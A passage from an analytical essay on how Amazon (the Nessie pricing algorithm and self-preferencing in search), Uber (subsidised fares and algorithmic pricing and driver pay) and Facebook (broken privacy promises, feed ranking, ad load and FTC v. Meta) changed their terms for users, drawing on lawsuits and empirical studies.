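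The complaint dates Nessie's start to 2014 in one place and 2015 in another. In April 2018 alone, shoppers bought more than 8 million items at prices Nessie had set, for almost $194 million. Amazon estimated that Nessie generated $334 million in extra profit in 2018 and more than $1 billion from 2016 to 2018. These figures exclude what shoppers overpaid at other stores that followed Amazon's price increases.

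Amazon turned Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, according to the FTC. It paused the algorithm for the Christmas season and for Prime Day, its annual sale, citing more media attention and more customers. In January 2017 it applied Nessie to twice as many products as before the holidays, to recover the profit it had missed. Later that year it expanded Nessie's use again to help close a $450 million gap in its expected operating profit, much as Google declared its code yellow when it was about to miss a target.

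Amazon stopped using Nessie in 2019, which the FTC attributes to scrutiny from regulators. In January 2022, as inflation threatened profits, the head of Amazon's stores raised the idea of reviving "[o]ur old friend Nessie" and changing how it chose products.

An Amazon spokesman told Fortune (2023) that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie, an old algorithm. According to GeekWire, Amazon said it had used Nessie to stop its price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that it scrapped the project because it didn't work as intended.

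Former employees have described a problem of this kind, according to another report by GeekWire. When Target held a sale, Amazon and other shops matched its prices, and prices stayed low after the sale because the shops were all still matching one another. It would be reasonable to use a tool that returned Amazon's price to its old level first so that the other shops would follow.

But that purpose doesn't explain the rest of the alleged conduct. The FTC says Nessie raised prices on products that Amazon was already selling at a profit. Amazon would need a tool for correcting unsustainable prices just as much at Christmas, and a manager would have no reason to use it more widely to meet a profit target. Nessie may have begun as a way to correct prices and become a source of profit once staff saw how much it earned. In March 2025 Chun finally dismissed New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's claims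 about Nessie, according to Law360, but the FTC alleges in its own complaint that Nessie was a separate unfair practice.

If both complaints are right, Amazon treated shoppers better on Prime Day and advertisers worse. It paused Nessie because the press and the public were watching prices, but it charged advertisers much larger surcharges than usual, after raising them gradually beforehand to disguise the increase. Shoppers got better terms when they were most likely to notice bad ones, as one would expect if Amazon's restraint depended on how much being caught would harm it.

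### Studies of the rankings

Amazon also sells products under its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, and could favour them in search. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) tested this in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*. They asked a panel of shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded what appeared in their Amazon searches and in what order. They compared Amazon's brands with other products that had similar observable characteristics.

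Amazon's own brands ranked higher than similar products, with a boost 30 to 60 percent as large as the one sponsored products got. Part of that boost might reflect qualities the researchers couldn't see, such as fewer returns. The comparison suggests that paid placement changes the order of results more than favouritism towards Amazon's own brands does, although that favouritism has attracted much of the political attention.

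The FTC's evidence that Amazon favoured its own products comes from inside the company. Amazon used to show a panel of recommendations from outside experts. After Amazon bought Ring, a video doorbell maker, Ring's staff complained that the panel recommended other companies' doorbells. The head of search objected to anything that seemed to "stack the deck" for Amazon's own products. The FTC alleges that Amazon overruled him and, where it sold a product of its own, showed the panel only if the experts had recommended that product.

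*Algorithmic Attention Rents* (O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato, 2023) gives a general explanation of how platforms can profit from showing people worse results. People have limited attention and mostly choose from the first few results, so a platform that decides the order decides who gets the attention. It can direct people to what suits them best, or it can sell some of the places and direct them to something worse. What it earns by selling places in this way is a rent, the economic term for income above what is needed to keep somebody supplying a good or service.

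Suppose the best lamp for a shopper is worth $5 more to her than its price, and an advertised lamp is worth $3 more than its price. If Amazon lists the advertised lamp first and she buys it, she is unknowingly $2 worse off than if she had bought the better one. The seller of the advertised lamp pays Amazon $1.50 for the click, and the seller of the better lamp loses a sale unless he advertises too. Amazon can therefore take value from both shoppers and sellers without changing any published price.

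The theory suggests checking where an advertised product would have ranked without payment, because a platform's unpaid ranking is its own estimate of what users want. In *Behind the Clicks* (2023), Rock, Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato compared products' positions on Amazon's pages with data on which products people clicked most. Position strongly influenced clicks, even when the product was an ad that Amazon's unpaid ranking had placed lower. The unpaid ranking is an imperfect benchmark because it can undervalue new products, as Amazon points out.

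### What shoppers gained

Shoppers have also gained a lot since 2014. Amazon offers more than a billion items. Prime, its subscription for free delivery, began in 2005 at $79 a year and promised two-day shipping. In 2019 Amazon began making one-day delivery the standard. By 2022 the fee had risen by $60 to $139, but about $38 of that increase only matched inflation, and the subscription also included films, music and games.

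The FTC says that Amazon's overall sales were still growing by more than 10 percent a year. It treats this as proof of monopoly power, since Amazon could make its search results worse without losing customers. But sales would also have grown this way if shoppers cared more about faster delivery than about a cluttered page. Sales figures can't show which explanation is right, because they don't show what people would have done if a rival had offered the same delivery and better search results.

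There is good evidence that shoppers' search pages got worse and that Nessie raised some prices, but it doesn't show that shoppers were worse off overall than in 2014. The reason for the timing is also uncertain. Bezos gave the instruction to expand advertising in a year when Amazon lost money. The loss may have increased the pressure for profit, but the complaint doesn't connect it to the instruction.

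In 2015 Amazon began letting some sellers offer Prime delivery without using its warehouses. At its peak the programme had about 15,000 sellers, and in 2018 they met their promised delivery dates more than 95 percent of the time. Early in 2019 Amazon executives learned that UPS was advertising its own warehouse service to these sellers, and one wrote that he was "losing [his] mind". A few months later Amazon closed the programme to new sellers. The FTC alleges that Amazon knew this would leave Prime members with fewer products and slow overall delivery, but cared more about keeping rival warehouse companies small.

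## Uber: subsidised fares, then prices and pay set trip by trip

Uber's app, which lets passengers book rides with drivers who use their own cars, launched in San Francisco in 2010. For most of its first decade, the company spent investors' money on low fares and good pay for drivers. It has since replaced its published rates with algorithms that set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay for each trip.

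### Fares that investors helped to pay

Uber raised about $15 billion between 2010 and August 2017, according to Reuters' *Investors Are Questioning the True Value of an Uber Ride* (2017). The money let it discount fares and pay drivers bonuses that sometimes exceeded $1,000. Some of this spending was the normal cost of attracting the first drivers and passengers in a new city. But in June 2017 Uber was still offering some people in San Francisco, its oldest market, half off their next ten rides. Travis Kalanick, who ran the company until that summer, had said that the low fares were temporary.

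The best-known estimate of the subsidy comes from Hubert Horan, a transport consultant. He calculated from Uber's financial statements that passengers in 2015 paid 41 percent of what their trips cost to provide. By his estimate, a $10 ride cost more than $24 to provide.

That probably overstates the subsidy, because the estimate seems to compare Uber's losses with its revenue, which was mostly its cut of the fares. Suppose passengers pay $100, drivers get $80, and Uber keeps $20 but spends $49. Uber's revenue covers 41 percent of its costs, but the fares cover 78 percent of the total cost of $129. Fares would have to rise by 29 percent to end the losses. If passengers were really paying only 41 percent of the total cost, fares would have to rise by 144 percent. Anyone who takes the 41 percent as the passengers' share will therefore excuse too much of what came later as the end of a subsidy.

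Competition made it hard for Uber to withdraw its subsidies. Its share of the US market fell from 85 percent to 78 percent in less than a year as Lyft grew. In India, a price war with Ola, a local company, pushed fares as low as 8 cents a kilometre. When Uber ended its expensive driver bonuses there, drivers went on strike and crippled the service.

### The stock listing and the path to profit

In the prospectus for its May 2019 stock market listing, Uber said it aimed to reduce driver incentives, the bonuses it paid on top of fares, and added that "we expect Driver dissatisfaction will generally increase" (Fortune, 2019). Drivers in several US cities were already planning a 12-hour strike. Uber also warned in the prospectus that a shortage of drivers in some markets might keep incentives high (Left Foot Forward, *Uber stock market filing bemoans being unable to reduce driver incentives further*,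 2019).

Uber lost $8.5 billion in 2019, more than half of it through stock awards to staff. Announcing the results in February 2020, chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi said that "the era of growth at all costs is over" and that investors increasingly wanted profitable growth.

The same results suggest that passenger rides were no longer the main cause of the losses. Uber's preferred measure of profit leaves out stock awards, depreciation, interest and tax. By that measure, the rides business made $1.5 billion in 2018 and $2.1 billion in 2019, before central costs. In the last quarter of 2019, its profit exceeded the cost of head office and platform research by $98 million. The measure is generous, since stock awards alone cost $243 million that quarter. Still, food delivery and self-driving cars were losing far more than rides.

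After the pandemic, the whole company became very profitable. Uber (2026) reported a profit of $8.7 billion for 2025 by a similar measure. Critics say it got there largely by keeping more of each fare. Horan (2025), in *Can Uber Ever Deliver?*, compares Uber's gains in 2022 with Lyft's in 2024, when Lyft raised its share of what passengers paid from 32 to 36 percent and drivers' receipts per trip fell by 6 percent. Uber says the critics' account of its recovery is false.

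### From a published rate to a price for each trip

Uber originally charged a published rate per mile and per minute and kept a fixed percentage of the fare. According to Fortune (2015), that percentage started at 20 in the United States and rose to 25 for newer drivers, and in 2015 Uber tested 30 percent on some trips in two Californian cities. When demand was high, a multiplier raised the fare and the driver's pay together.

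Uber's fixed percentage cut protected drivers, perhaps without their noticing, by giving them a share of any fare increase. With a 25 percent cut, the driver gets $15 of a $20 fare and Uber gets $5. If Uber raises the fare to $24, the driver gets $18, or $3 of the extra $4.

Uber removed this protection in two steps. In June 2016 it began quoting US passengers a price before the trip (Fortune, 2016). *Uber's New Fare System Raises Its Cut While Angering Drivers* (Morris, 2017) reports that by May 2017 drivers' pay in 14 large markets no longer depended on what passengers paid. Uber used past trips to estimate what people would pay on a given route, while drivers still earned the old rate per mile and minute. If Uber now raises the $20 fare to $24, the driver still gets $15 and Uber gets $9, so its cut rises from 25 to 37.5 percent. Reuters noted that this let Uber in effect charge more without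 raising its rate per mile. Uber also lowered the price of some shared rides without cutting the driver's pay, so passengers sometimes gained.

Uber then began setting drivers' pay by algorithm too. It tested this in California in 2019 and extended it to many US cities in early 2022. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) describes a 20.9-mile trip in Columbus, Ohio, for which the driver received $14.55 and Uber $13.49. The driver said he used to average about $1 a mile, which would have brought him about $21. Uber replied that his trips weren't necessarily typical. It introduced a similar system, called dynamic pricing, in London in February 2023 and had extended it across the UK by that summer.

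Uber's defence is that US drivers see an offer before they accept it. *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*, in the San Francisco Public Press, quotes a spokesman saying that drivers "have full control" and can decide which trips are worth their time. Len Sherman, who teaches at Columbia Business School, replies that Uber now has to pay only the least that any driver will accept for each trip. Suppose three drivers near a passenger would do the job for $9, $12 and $15. A published rate of $15 gives the first driver $6 more than his minimum. If an algorithm can guess that minimum, Uber can offer him $9 and keep the $6. Khosrowshahi told investors in February 2024 that Uber's focus was on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

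### What 1.5 million British trips show

The most detailed independent evidence comes from Britain, where people have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 1.5 million trips that 258 drivers made between 2016 and 2024. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requests this data for drivers. Uber's files didn't link fares to payments, so the researchers matched them by time.

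They measured hourly pay in two ways. One counts all the time a driver is available for work, the definition of working time that an employment tribunal adopted and the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021. The other, which Uber prefers, counts only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one.

| Average pay per hour, adjusted for inflation | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
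|---|---|---|---|
| Including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Drivers still had to pay for fuel, insurance and repairs out of these amounts.

Dividing the first row by the second implies that paid activity took up about 60 percent of drivers' working time before the change and 53 percent after it. This suggests that most of the fall in hourly pay came from longer waits between jobs. Extra waiting costs Uber almost nothing, and passengers get a car sooner. Drivers who took part in the research blamed a recruitment drive that had put too many cars on the road. If they were right, the pricing algorithm wasn't the main cause of their lower pay, although Uber controlled both recruitment and the algorithm.

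The researchers also followed 114 drivers who worked throughout the two years. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly earnings fell 8 percent, from £18.52 to £17.07. This drop is smaller than the one across all drivers by the paper's own figures, although the paper describes it as larger.

Pay also became harder to predict, at least for a time. The researchers trained models to estimate a trip's pay from more than 60 variables, such as distance and time of day, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022. One trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, so what drivers had learned about which jobs paid well became a bad guide. But a model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024. The new system had patterns that could be learned, though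 a single driver has far less data to learn from than the researchers did.

### How a stable average hid the change

Uber had said that its cut in Britain had been stable for many years and that very high cuts were "not the case when averaged out over the week". The study partly supports this. Uber's mean cut was still 25 percent after dynamic pricing began, but the median was 29 percent. Uber took more than half the fare on some trips, but trips on which it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid pulled the mean down.

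The average cut hides the more important fact that Uber took a larger percentage of more expensive trips. Suppose a driver makes one trip for £10 and another for £30. With a fixed cut of 25 percent, Uber keeps £2.50 and £7.50, or £10 in all. If it takes 10 percent of the first fare and 40 percent of the second, the average of the two percentages is still 25, but Uber keeps £1 and £12, or £13 in all. That is 30 percent more from the same two fares, and Uber could truthfully tell the driver that its average cut hadn't changed. Reuben Binns said in the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* that the more the customer paid, the less the driver earned per minute.

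The researchers subtracted drivers' pay from the fares Uber collected to calculate its surplus for each hour a driver spent on trips. This surplus rose 38 percent, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Uber has other costs, so the surplus isn't the same as profit.

Dynamic pricing may explain only part of that 38 percent. In this data Uber's commission was still 20 percent during 2020, so the earlier period mixes an old rate with a newer one. The paper's figures for hourly pay are adjusted for inflation, but there is no indication that its figures for the surplus are, and British consumer prices rose by about a fifth between the two periods. If fares per hour had only kept up with prices, and Uber's cut had risen from an average of 22.5 percent to 25 percent, the surplus would have risen by a third with no change of algorithm. The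 finding that Uber took a larger cut of more expensive trips is more reliable, because it comes from comparing trips within the new system.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. The 258 drivers in the study, out of about 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain, volunteered through a campaigning group, so they may have had more complaints than most. Take rates are missing for the year before dynamic pricing because Uber changed what its files recorded when it adapted to the Supreme Court ruling. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed over the same period, so the researchers can't isolate the algorithm's effect.

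### Why American estimates disagree

Sherman's first study, published in 2025, examined 24,532 trips by a single American driver. *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Take Rates* (2025), a briefing from the workers' rights group NELP, reports that Uber's share of the fares rose from about 32 percent when upfront pricing began to 42 percent by late 2024. A second study covered about 50,000 trips over nine years by three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa. Business Insider's *Uber's Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) reports that Uber took no more than 20 percent of their fares about ten years ago and more than 50 percent in some of those cities in 2026. Fares and pay began to diverge in 2019, when Uber cut drivers' pay, and diverged much faster from 2022.

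*FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern among a larger group of drivers in Colorado. The researchers built a web tool that lets drivers share their trip records, and collected data on 76,625 rides by 45 drivers. Uber's average cut from 2017 to 2024 was 30 percent. It peaked at about 44 percent around 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24 percent in 2024 before rising again. So when Sherman's driver was losing a larger share of each fare than ever, the Colorado drivers were losing a much smaller share than two years earlier. The Colorado average is probably too high, if anything, because the researchers left out rides on which Uber lost money.

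A handful of drivers can't represent a country, and Uber may well set its cut differently from city to city. *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), a Drivers Union analysis of tax data, puts Uber's take per trip in Seattle at $4.69 in 2019 and $13.06 in 2024. In all these sources, the cut is no longer fixed and is often well above the old 20 or 25 percent, but they differ on how far it has risen and whether it has risen steadily.

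Uber gives a far lower figure, saying in January 2026 that it had kept an average of 21 percent of each fare in the third quarter of 2025. The figures may differ partly because they count different things. Suppose a passenger pays $30, of which $15 goes to the driver, $9 to insurance, taxes and airport charges, and $6 to Uber. A researcher who sees only the fare and the driver's pay will report a take rate of 50 percent, while Uber can report 20 percent. In Britain, the weekly figures Uber gives drivers leave out third-party fees and passengers' discounts. A rise in the researcher's take rate shows that drivers get a smaller share of the fare, but Uber may not have gained if insurance has become more expensive.

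Data from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *The 2026 Annual Gig Mobility Report* (2026), by Gridwise, which makes an earnings app for drivers, found that US passengers paid nearly 10 percent more in 2025. Platform fees per trip rose by over 33 percent and drivers' gross pay per trip by 3.6 percent. In the second quarter of 2026, drivers' pay per trip reached a record $15.78, up 7.6 percent from a year before, according to Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy*. Bonuses were growing even faster. But pay had only just passed its 2021 peak, and US consumer prices had risen by about a fifth since then, so drivers' pay per trip was still worth less than in 2021.

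### The end of a subsidy, or market power?

Some of the increase in fares only ended Uber's losses. In 2019 Uber lost $2.7 billion by its preferred measure on 6.9 billion trips, including food deliveries, or about 39 cents a trip. In 2025 it made $8.7 billion, and by the end of that year it was handling trips at a rate of 15 billion a year, which implies a profit of about 60 cents a trip. By this rough calculation, Uber's result per trip improved by about a dollar, of which some 40 cents ended the losses and 60 cents became profit.

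That profit isn't all due to market power, since Uber also cut costs and investors expect a return on the billions they put in. The calculation also doesn't separate passengers from drivers, rides from meals, or the United States from everywhere else. But it suggests that the end of the subsidy can't explain the whole change. The rides business was already more than covering its share of costs at the end of 2019, before Uber set US drivers' pay by algorithm in most cities.

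Lyft is a useful comparison because it does little except rides. It kept 36 percent of what passengers paid in 2024 and still made an operating loss of $112 million, so a large cut doesn't prove large profits. Lyft's prices were 14 percent below Uber's, according to Gridwise data in Entrepreneur's *Uber and Lyft Got Pricier Last Year*, yet Uber remained the market leader. Passengers can keep both apps on their phones, so few are locked in by the difficulty of switching. Uber's advantage is more likely a network effect, since the app with the most drivers can usually send a car soonest, and people will pay extra for that.

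Both companies can also find out who will pay more. Consumer Reports had 174 volunteers check prices for more than 40 routes on Uber and Lyft at nearly the same moment, and on every route different people saw different prices. On the 30 routes it tested remotely, the highest price was typically 50 percent above the lowest. Promotions and discounts explain some of these gaps. They also mean the subsidy never ended on a single date, because a company that prices each trip separately can keep subsidising customers it might lose while charging loyal ones more than the ride costs to provide.

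The old and new terms are easier to compare for drivers than for passengers. British drivers had a published rate and a known commission, and the rides business as a whole was making money while those terms were in force. Uber then used an algorithm to take a larger share of most fares, about three years after Khosrowshahi told investors that growth alone was no longer enough. This meets the four-part test, although the pandemic came between his statement and the change, and the link between the algorithm and lower hourly pay remains unproved. Passengers have a weaker case, because a fare below cost is a poor benchmark for what they should pay now.

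Uber's worldwide accounts make it uncertain whether even drivers have lost out. In the last quarter of 2019, its adjusted revenue from rides was 22.5 percent of what passengers paid. If that is comparable with the 21 percent it reported for 2025, its average cut hasn't risen. Uber could still be taking a larger cut in some countries and on more expensive trips, as it did in Britain.

### What drivers can see

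Most drivers can't check what share of each fare Uber takes. British drivers used to find each customer's fare in their weekly earnings report, but Uber removed the fares after it introduced dynamic pricing. It also barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. One driver had learned by asking that a passenger paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32. Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing British drivers its average cut for the week, which can stay at 25 percent while Uber takes more money. According to NELP, Uber had published its worldwide take rate for rides every quarter until 2025.

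The Colorado drivers guessed that Uber kept 55 percent of their fares, when it actually kept 33 percent. They thought 21 percent would be fair. Google's advertisers mostly blamed rising prices on the season or their competitors, but Uber's drivers may assume the worst because they see only one side of each transaction and know that Uber is hiding the other.

Union organisers in Colorado used the FairFare data to argue for a state law, which the governor signed in June 2024. Since 1 February 2025, Uber and Lyft have had to show both the driver and the passenger, on a single screen at the end of each trip, how much the passenger paid and how much the driver received before tips. The law sets no minimum pay and no limit on the company's share.

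## Facebook: privacy promises, the news feed and advertising

Facebook began in 2004 as a website for Harvard students, and the company renamed itself Meta in 2021. The site has always been free, but over time it has collected more data about its users, shown them more ads and changed what appears in the news feed, the stream of posts people see when they open the app. The evidence of harm is much stronger for some of these changes than for others.

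### The promise not to track

In 2006 about 100 million people used MySpace and 12 million used Facebook. Dina Srinivasan argues in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019) that Facebook overtook its rival partly by promising more privacy. Both networks were free, so they competed on quality, and news reports were blaming MySpace's openness for sexual assaults and suicides. Anyone could see a MySpace profile by default. Facebook at first admitted only people with a university email address, and by default it showed a profile only to the user's friends and classmates.

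In its privacy policy of December 2004, Facebook also promised, "We do not and will not use cookies to collect private information". Cookies are small files that a website places on a visitor's computer and can later use to recognise that computer. A website can normally read its cookies only when someone visits it, but if another site includes a piece of Facebook's code, the visitor's browser contacts Facebook as well. Facebook can then learn which page the person is reading and, if the person has an account, usually their real name.

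Digitopoly's *Are broken promises an antitrust violation?* (2019), a reply to Srinivasan by an early Facebook user, questions whether such statements were promises. The wording is vague, since a list of the pages someone has read may or may not count as "private information". The cookie passages that Srinivasan quotes from the 2006 and 2007 policies also lack that sentence. Her evidence is stronger for 2007 to 2011, when Facebook's staff specifically denied tracking people across the web.

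### Beacon and the user votes

On 6 November 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, a piece of code that Blockbuster, The New York Times and other partners put on their websites. When someone rented a film, for example, a box appeared with the option "No, Thanks". Unless the person clicked it, Facebook published the details on their Facebook page. A Facebook vice-president said the company learned nothing about people who declined. Within hours a security researcher, Stefan Berteau, showed that Beacon sent Facebook data on people who had declined, had logged out or had no account.

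About 50,000 people signed a petition against Beacon within days, and the retailer Overstock withdrew. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, apologised on 5 December and let users switch Beacon off. Facebook later closed it. Srinivasan takes this retreat as evidence that competition then constrained Facebook, since MySpace still had twice as many users.

On 26 February 2009, Facebook announced that users would be able to vote on the documents governing the service (Facebook, 2009). Srinivasan connects this to Beacon, but a more immediate cause was a dispute over Facebook's terms of service. Facebook had just changed the terms, and restored the old ones after the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, threatened to complain to the FTC, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*. Fear of regulators may therefore have mattered as much as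 fear of rivals.

A vote was binding only if more than 30 percent of active users took part. No vote came close:

| Vote | Ballots cast | Ballots needed | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | about 609,000 by the last morning | 60 million | 0.3% |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | over 270 million | 0.04% |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | about 300 million | 0.07% |

The 2009 count comes from *Facebook users' vote ending way short of threshold* (Ortutay, 2009), and the 2012 counts come from The Daily Dot. About 75 percent of voters in 2009 chose the new terms, which EPIC supported in *Facebook Gets Ready to Adopt Terms of Service* (2009). The Associated Press (2009) reported that Facebook said after the vote it would consider lowering the threshold, but the threshold was still 30 percent three years later.

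When Facebook (2012) opened the June vote, it noted that since 2009 it had grown from 200 million users to more than 900 million, and from a small private company into a newly public one. DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012) reported that Facebook proposed in November to abolish the votes. Facebook put this plan and other policy changes to a last vote in December. According to Help Net Security's *Facebook changes privacy policies, scraps user voting*, 589,141 people, or 88 percent of voters, wanted to keep the existing policies. Turnout was far too low to bind Facebook, and it went ahead with the changes.

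The votes were a weak commitment from the start, because a company that planned to break its promises could have offered them with little risk. They became weaker as Facebook grew, since every ten new users who ignored the votes added three to the number of ballots needed.

### Tracking through the Like button

In April 2010 Facebook introduced the Like button, which let people recommend a web page to their friends. More than 50,000 sites added it or a similar Facebook tool within a week. Browsers fetched the button from Facebook's servers, so Facebook could learn which page a person was on even if they never clicked the button. That November the Dutch researcher Arnold Roosendaal showed that Facebook was also receiving cookies that identified its users. In 2010 and 2011 Facebook repeatedly said it didn't use this data to target ads.

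On 12 June 2014 Facebook announced that it would start using people's browsing on other websites to target advertising. By then its code was on about 30 percent of the million most-visited websites.

Advertisers gained better targeting, and some users may have seen more relevant ads, but users lost the protection Facebook had promised them. Publishers were also harmed. They had added the buttons to attract readers, and Facebook could now use what it learned about those readers to compete for the same advertisers. If a newspaper charged $20 to show an ad to a thousand of its readers, Facebook might offer to reach the same people for $5.

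Srinivasan argues that Facebook could track users on other websites in 2014 because they no longer had anywhere else to go. The order of events supports her, but the timing doesn't fit closely. By her account, MySpace stopped growing in 2008, yet Facebook was still denying the practice in 2011. Google announced the closure of Orkut, the last rival she discusses, more than two weeks after Facebook announced the tracking. Facebook's stock market listing in May 2012 may have mattered more than the loss of rivals. Facebook may also have waited until its code was on enough websites to make the data valuable.

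Facebook was already making money on its earlier terms, with a profit of $229 million in 2009, when it introduced the votes. The change therefore wasn't just the end of a subsidy. A Bloomberg columnist called Srinivasan's reading of this history "selective, although not inaccurate" in BloombergQuint's *Facebook Grew Too Big to Care About Privacy*.

### Four aims for one feed

The order of posts in the feed depends on what its ranking algorithm rewards. Suppose a user could see these three:

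| Post | Chance that she comments | Expected viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 2% | 5 seconds |
| A news page's article on a political row | 6% | 10 seconds |
| A stranger's cooking video | 1% | 40 seconds |

A feed that favours friends puts a friend's photo first. One that rewards comments puts an article with many comments first, and one that rewards viewing time puts a video first. If Facebook sells positions, a news page can buy the top place in any of these feeds.

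In its early years Facebook mainly showed people their friends' posts. Businesses and publishers then set up free pages and gathered followers. In 2012 Facebook began letting these pages pay to show individual posts to more people, and in 2014 it told businesses that their unpaid posts were reaching fewer people because far more posts were competing for space. If a bakery's posts used to reach 1,500 of its 10,000 followers and now reach 500, it has to pay to reach the other 1,000, even though they had asked to hear from it. In Doctorow's account, this is the stage when Facebook takes back the free traffic that had attracted businesses. Users may have been glad to see fewer unpaid promotions, but they saw paid ones instead.

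In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, especially among friends and family. He expected people to see less from businesses and publishers and to spend less time on Facebook. Publishers that relied on Facebook for readers lost traffic. Users were supposed to benefit, but a ranking that rewards comments can also favour posts that start quarrels. Facebook's researchers warned that this was happening, according to internal documents leaked in 2021.

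Most recently, Facebook shifted its feed toward videos from strangers, chosen by an algorithm. TikTok, which is built around such videos, arrived in the United States in 2018, and Meta copied it with Reels, on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook looking at friends' content, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in an antitrust ruling on Meta. This shift makes a large following less valuable to businesses, though a good video can now reach people who have never heard of its maker.

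Users say in surveys that they want to see more from their friends. But when Facebook raised or lowered the amount of friends' content by 20 percent in experiments, people spent virtually the same amount of time on the site. Instagram users with Reels spent almost 50 percent more time on the app than a group from whom Meta withheld it, and they were about 5 percent less likely to stop using Instagram. These results show that Reels wasn't driving users away, but they don't prove that it made anyone better off, because people can spend more time on an app than they think is good for them.

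Friends were also posting less. "We are running out of [friends and family] inventory to show our users," according to an Instagram presentation. Reels carried fewer ads than the rest of the feed, so the change cost Meta revenue at first. It looks more like a response to a strong competitor than an attempt to exploit captive users.

### What ads cost users

Meta has steadily increased the ad load on Facebook and Instagram, and sets it separately for each person. It shows more ads to the people it predicts will cut their use least in response. Suppose an extra ad per session would make Ann use Facebook 10 percent less and Ben 1 percent less. Ben gets the extra ad, even if both find it equally annoying. Meta counts annoyance only by what it costs the company, as Google does with its penalty for ad blindness, but Meta calculates that cost for each user.

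Zuckerberg described ad load to Meta's board as a "tax", but the burden appears to be small for most people. Users to whom Facebook shows no ads spend only 7 percent more time on it. Meta estimated that cutting teenagers' ad load by 80 percent would make them use Facebook only 3 percent more often. In Europe, where Meta offers versions without ads for €5.99 a month on the web or €7.99 in the apps, fewer than one user in 10,000 has subscribed.

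*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used a long-running experiment to put a value on the harm from ads on Facebook. Facebook had randomly assigned 0.5 percent of its users to see no ads in their feeds. The researchers offered people in this group and in the ordinary group money to deactivate their accounts, and designed the choices so that people did best by revealing what Facebook was worth to them. The published version reports no significant difference in how much the two groups valued Facebook, in a sample of 53,083 people.

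The sample was large enough for the null result to be informative. In the 2024 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the median value of access to Facebook at $31.95 a month, and their method could detect a difference of $3.18. They could therefore rule out that ads reduced Facebook's value to the median user by more than about 10 percent. The growth in ad load probably also reduced it by less than that, since going from a few ads to today's level is a smaller change than going from none.

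The researchers suggest that ads may bother people little, or may offset the annoyance by helping them find things they want. Four of the seven authors worked at Meta, but the random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss for that reason.

The experiment couldn't survey people who had already left Facebook because of its ads, so the group that saw ads may have contained unusually tolerant users. People in the ad-free group also had friends who still saw ads, so the experiment couldn't detect whether removing everyone's ads would lead people to post more, which might make Facebook more valuable. It compared feeds with and without ads, so it didn't measure what users lost when Facebook began tracking them on other websites.

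The $31.95 also doesn't measure how good Facebook is compared with what a competitive market would offer. The parent in Doctorow's baseball example might demand a lot of money to leave Facebook while disliking almost everything about it.

### FTC v. Meta

The FTC sued Facebook in December 2020, alleging that it had illegally kept a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. After a trial of more than six weeks, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025.

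Facebook had never charged users, so the FTC argued that it had in effect raised its price by lowering its quality. Boasberg rejected all three parts of this argument:

| The FTC's argument | Boasberg's answer |
|---|---|
| Meta showed more ads | The ads had become more relevant, and the apps had gained many features |
| Users' opinion of Meta fell in surveys | The surveys mostly reflected news coverage of the company |
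| Meta neglected friends' posts | Friends posted less, and users spent more time on Reels |

Boasberg's reasoning about ads is open to question. He wrote that if Meta could profitably have shown today's number of ads years ago, it would have done so, which implied that the ads had improved. But the number could also have risen because growing lock-in let Meta show more ads that were just as annoying as before, or because Meta had held back ads while its network was growing, as in Krugman's model. Boasberg had better evidence in the steadily rising rate at which people bought things through Meta's ads.

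He found it "impossible to believe" that users would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of ten years ago. But he left open the possibility that the apps had improved and were still worse than they would be with more competition. Since the FTC's three arguments about quality didn't include tracking, his answers to them don't contradict Srinivasan.

Meta won mainly because it now competes with TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg considered the best evidence to be an experiment by John List, an economist who testified for Meta. List recruited 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. Those who were paid cut their use by about two-thirds. People paid to avoid Facebook moved more of their time to YouTube than to any other app, followed by Instagram and TikTok. The experiment shows where people go when they leave Facebook, but not how much worse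 Facebook would have to get before they left. Boasberg acknowledged that no evidence measured that directly.

He also held that the FTC had to prove Meta has a monopoly now. He accepted that personal social networking may have been a separate market in 2012, 2014 or even 2020. His ruling therefore leaves open the possibility that Facebook was free to exploit its users in 2014 and has faced stronger competition since.

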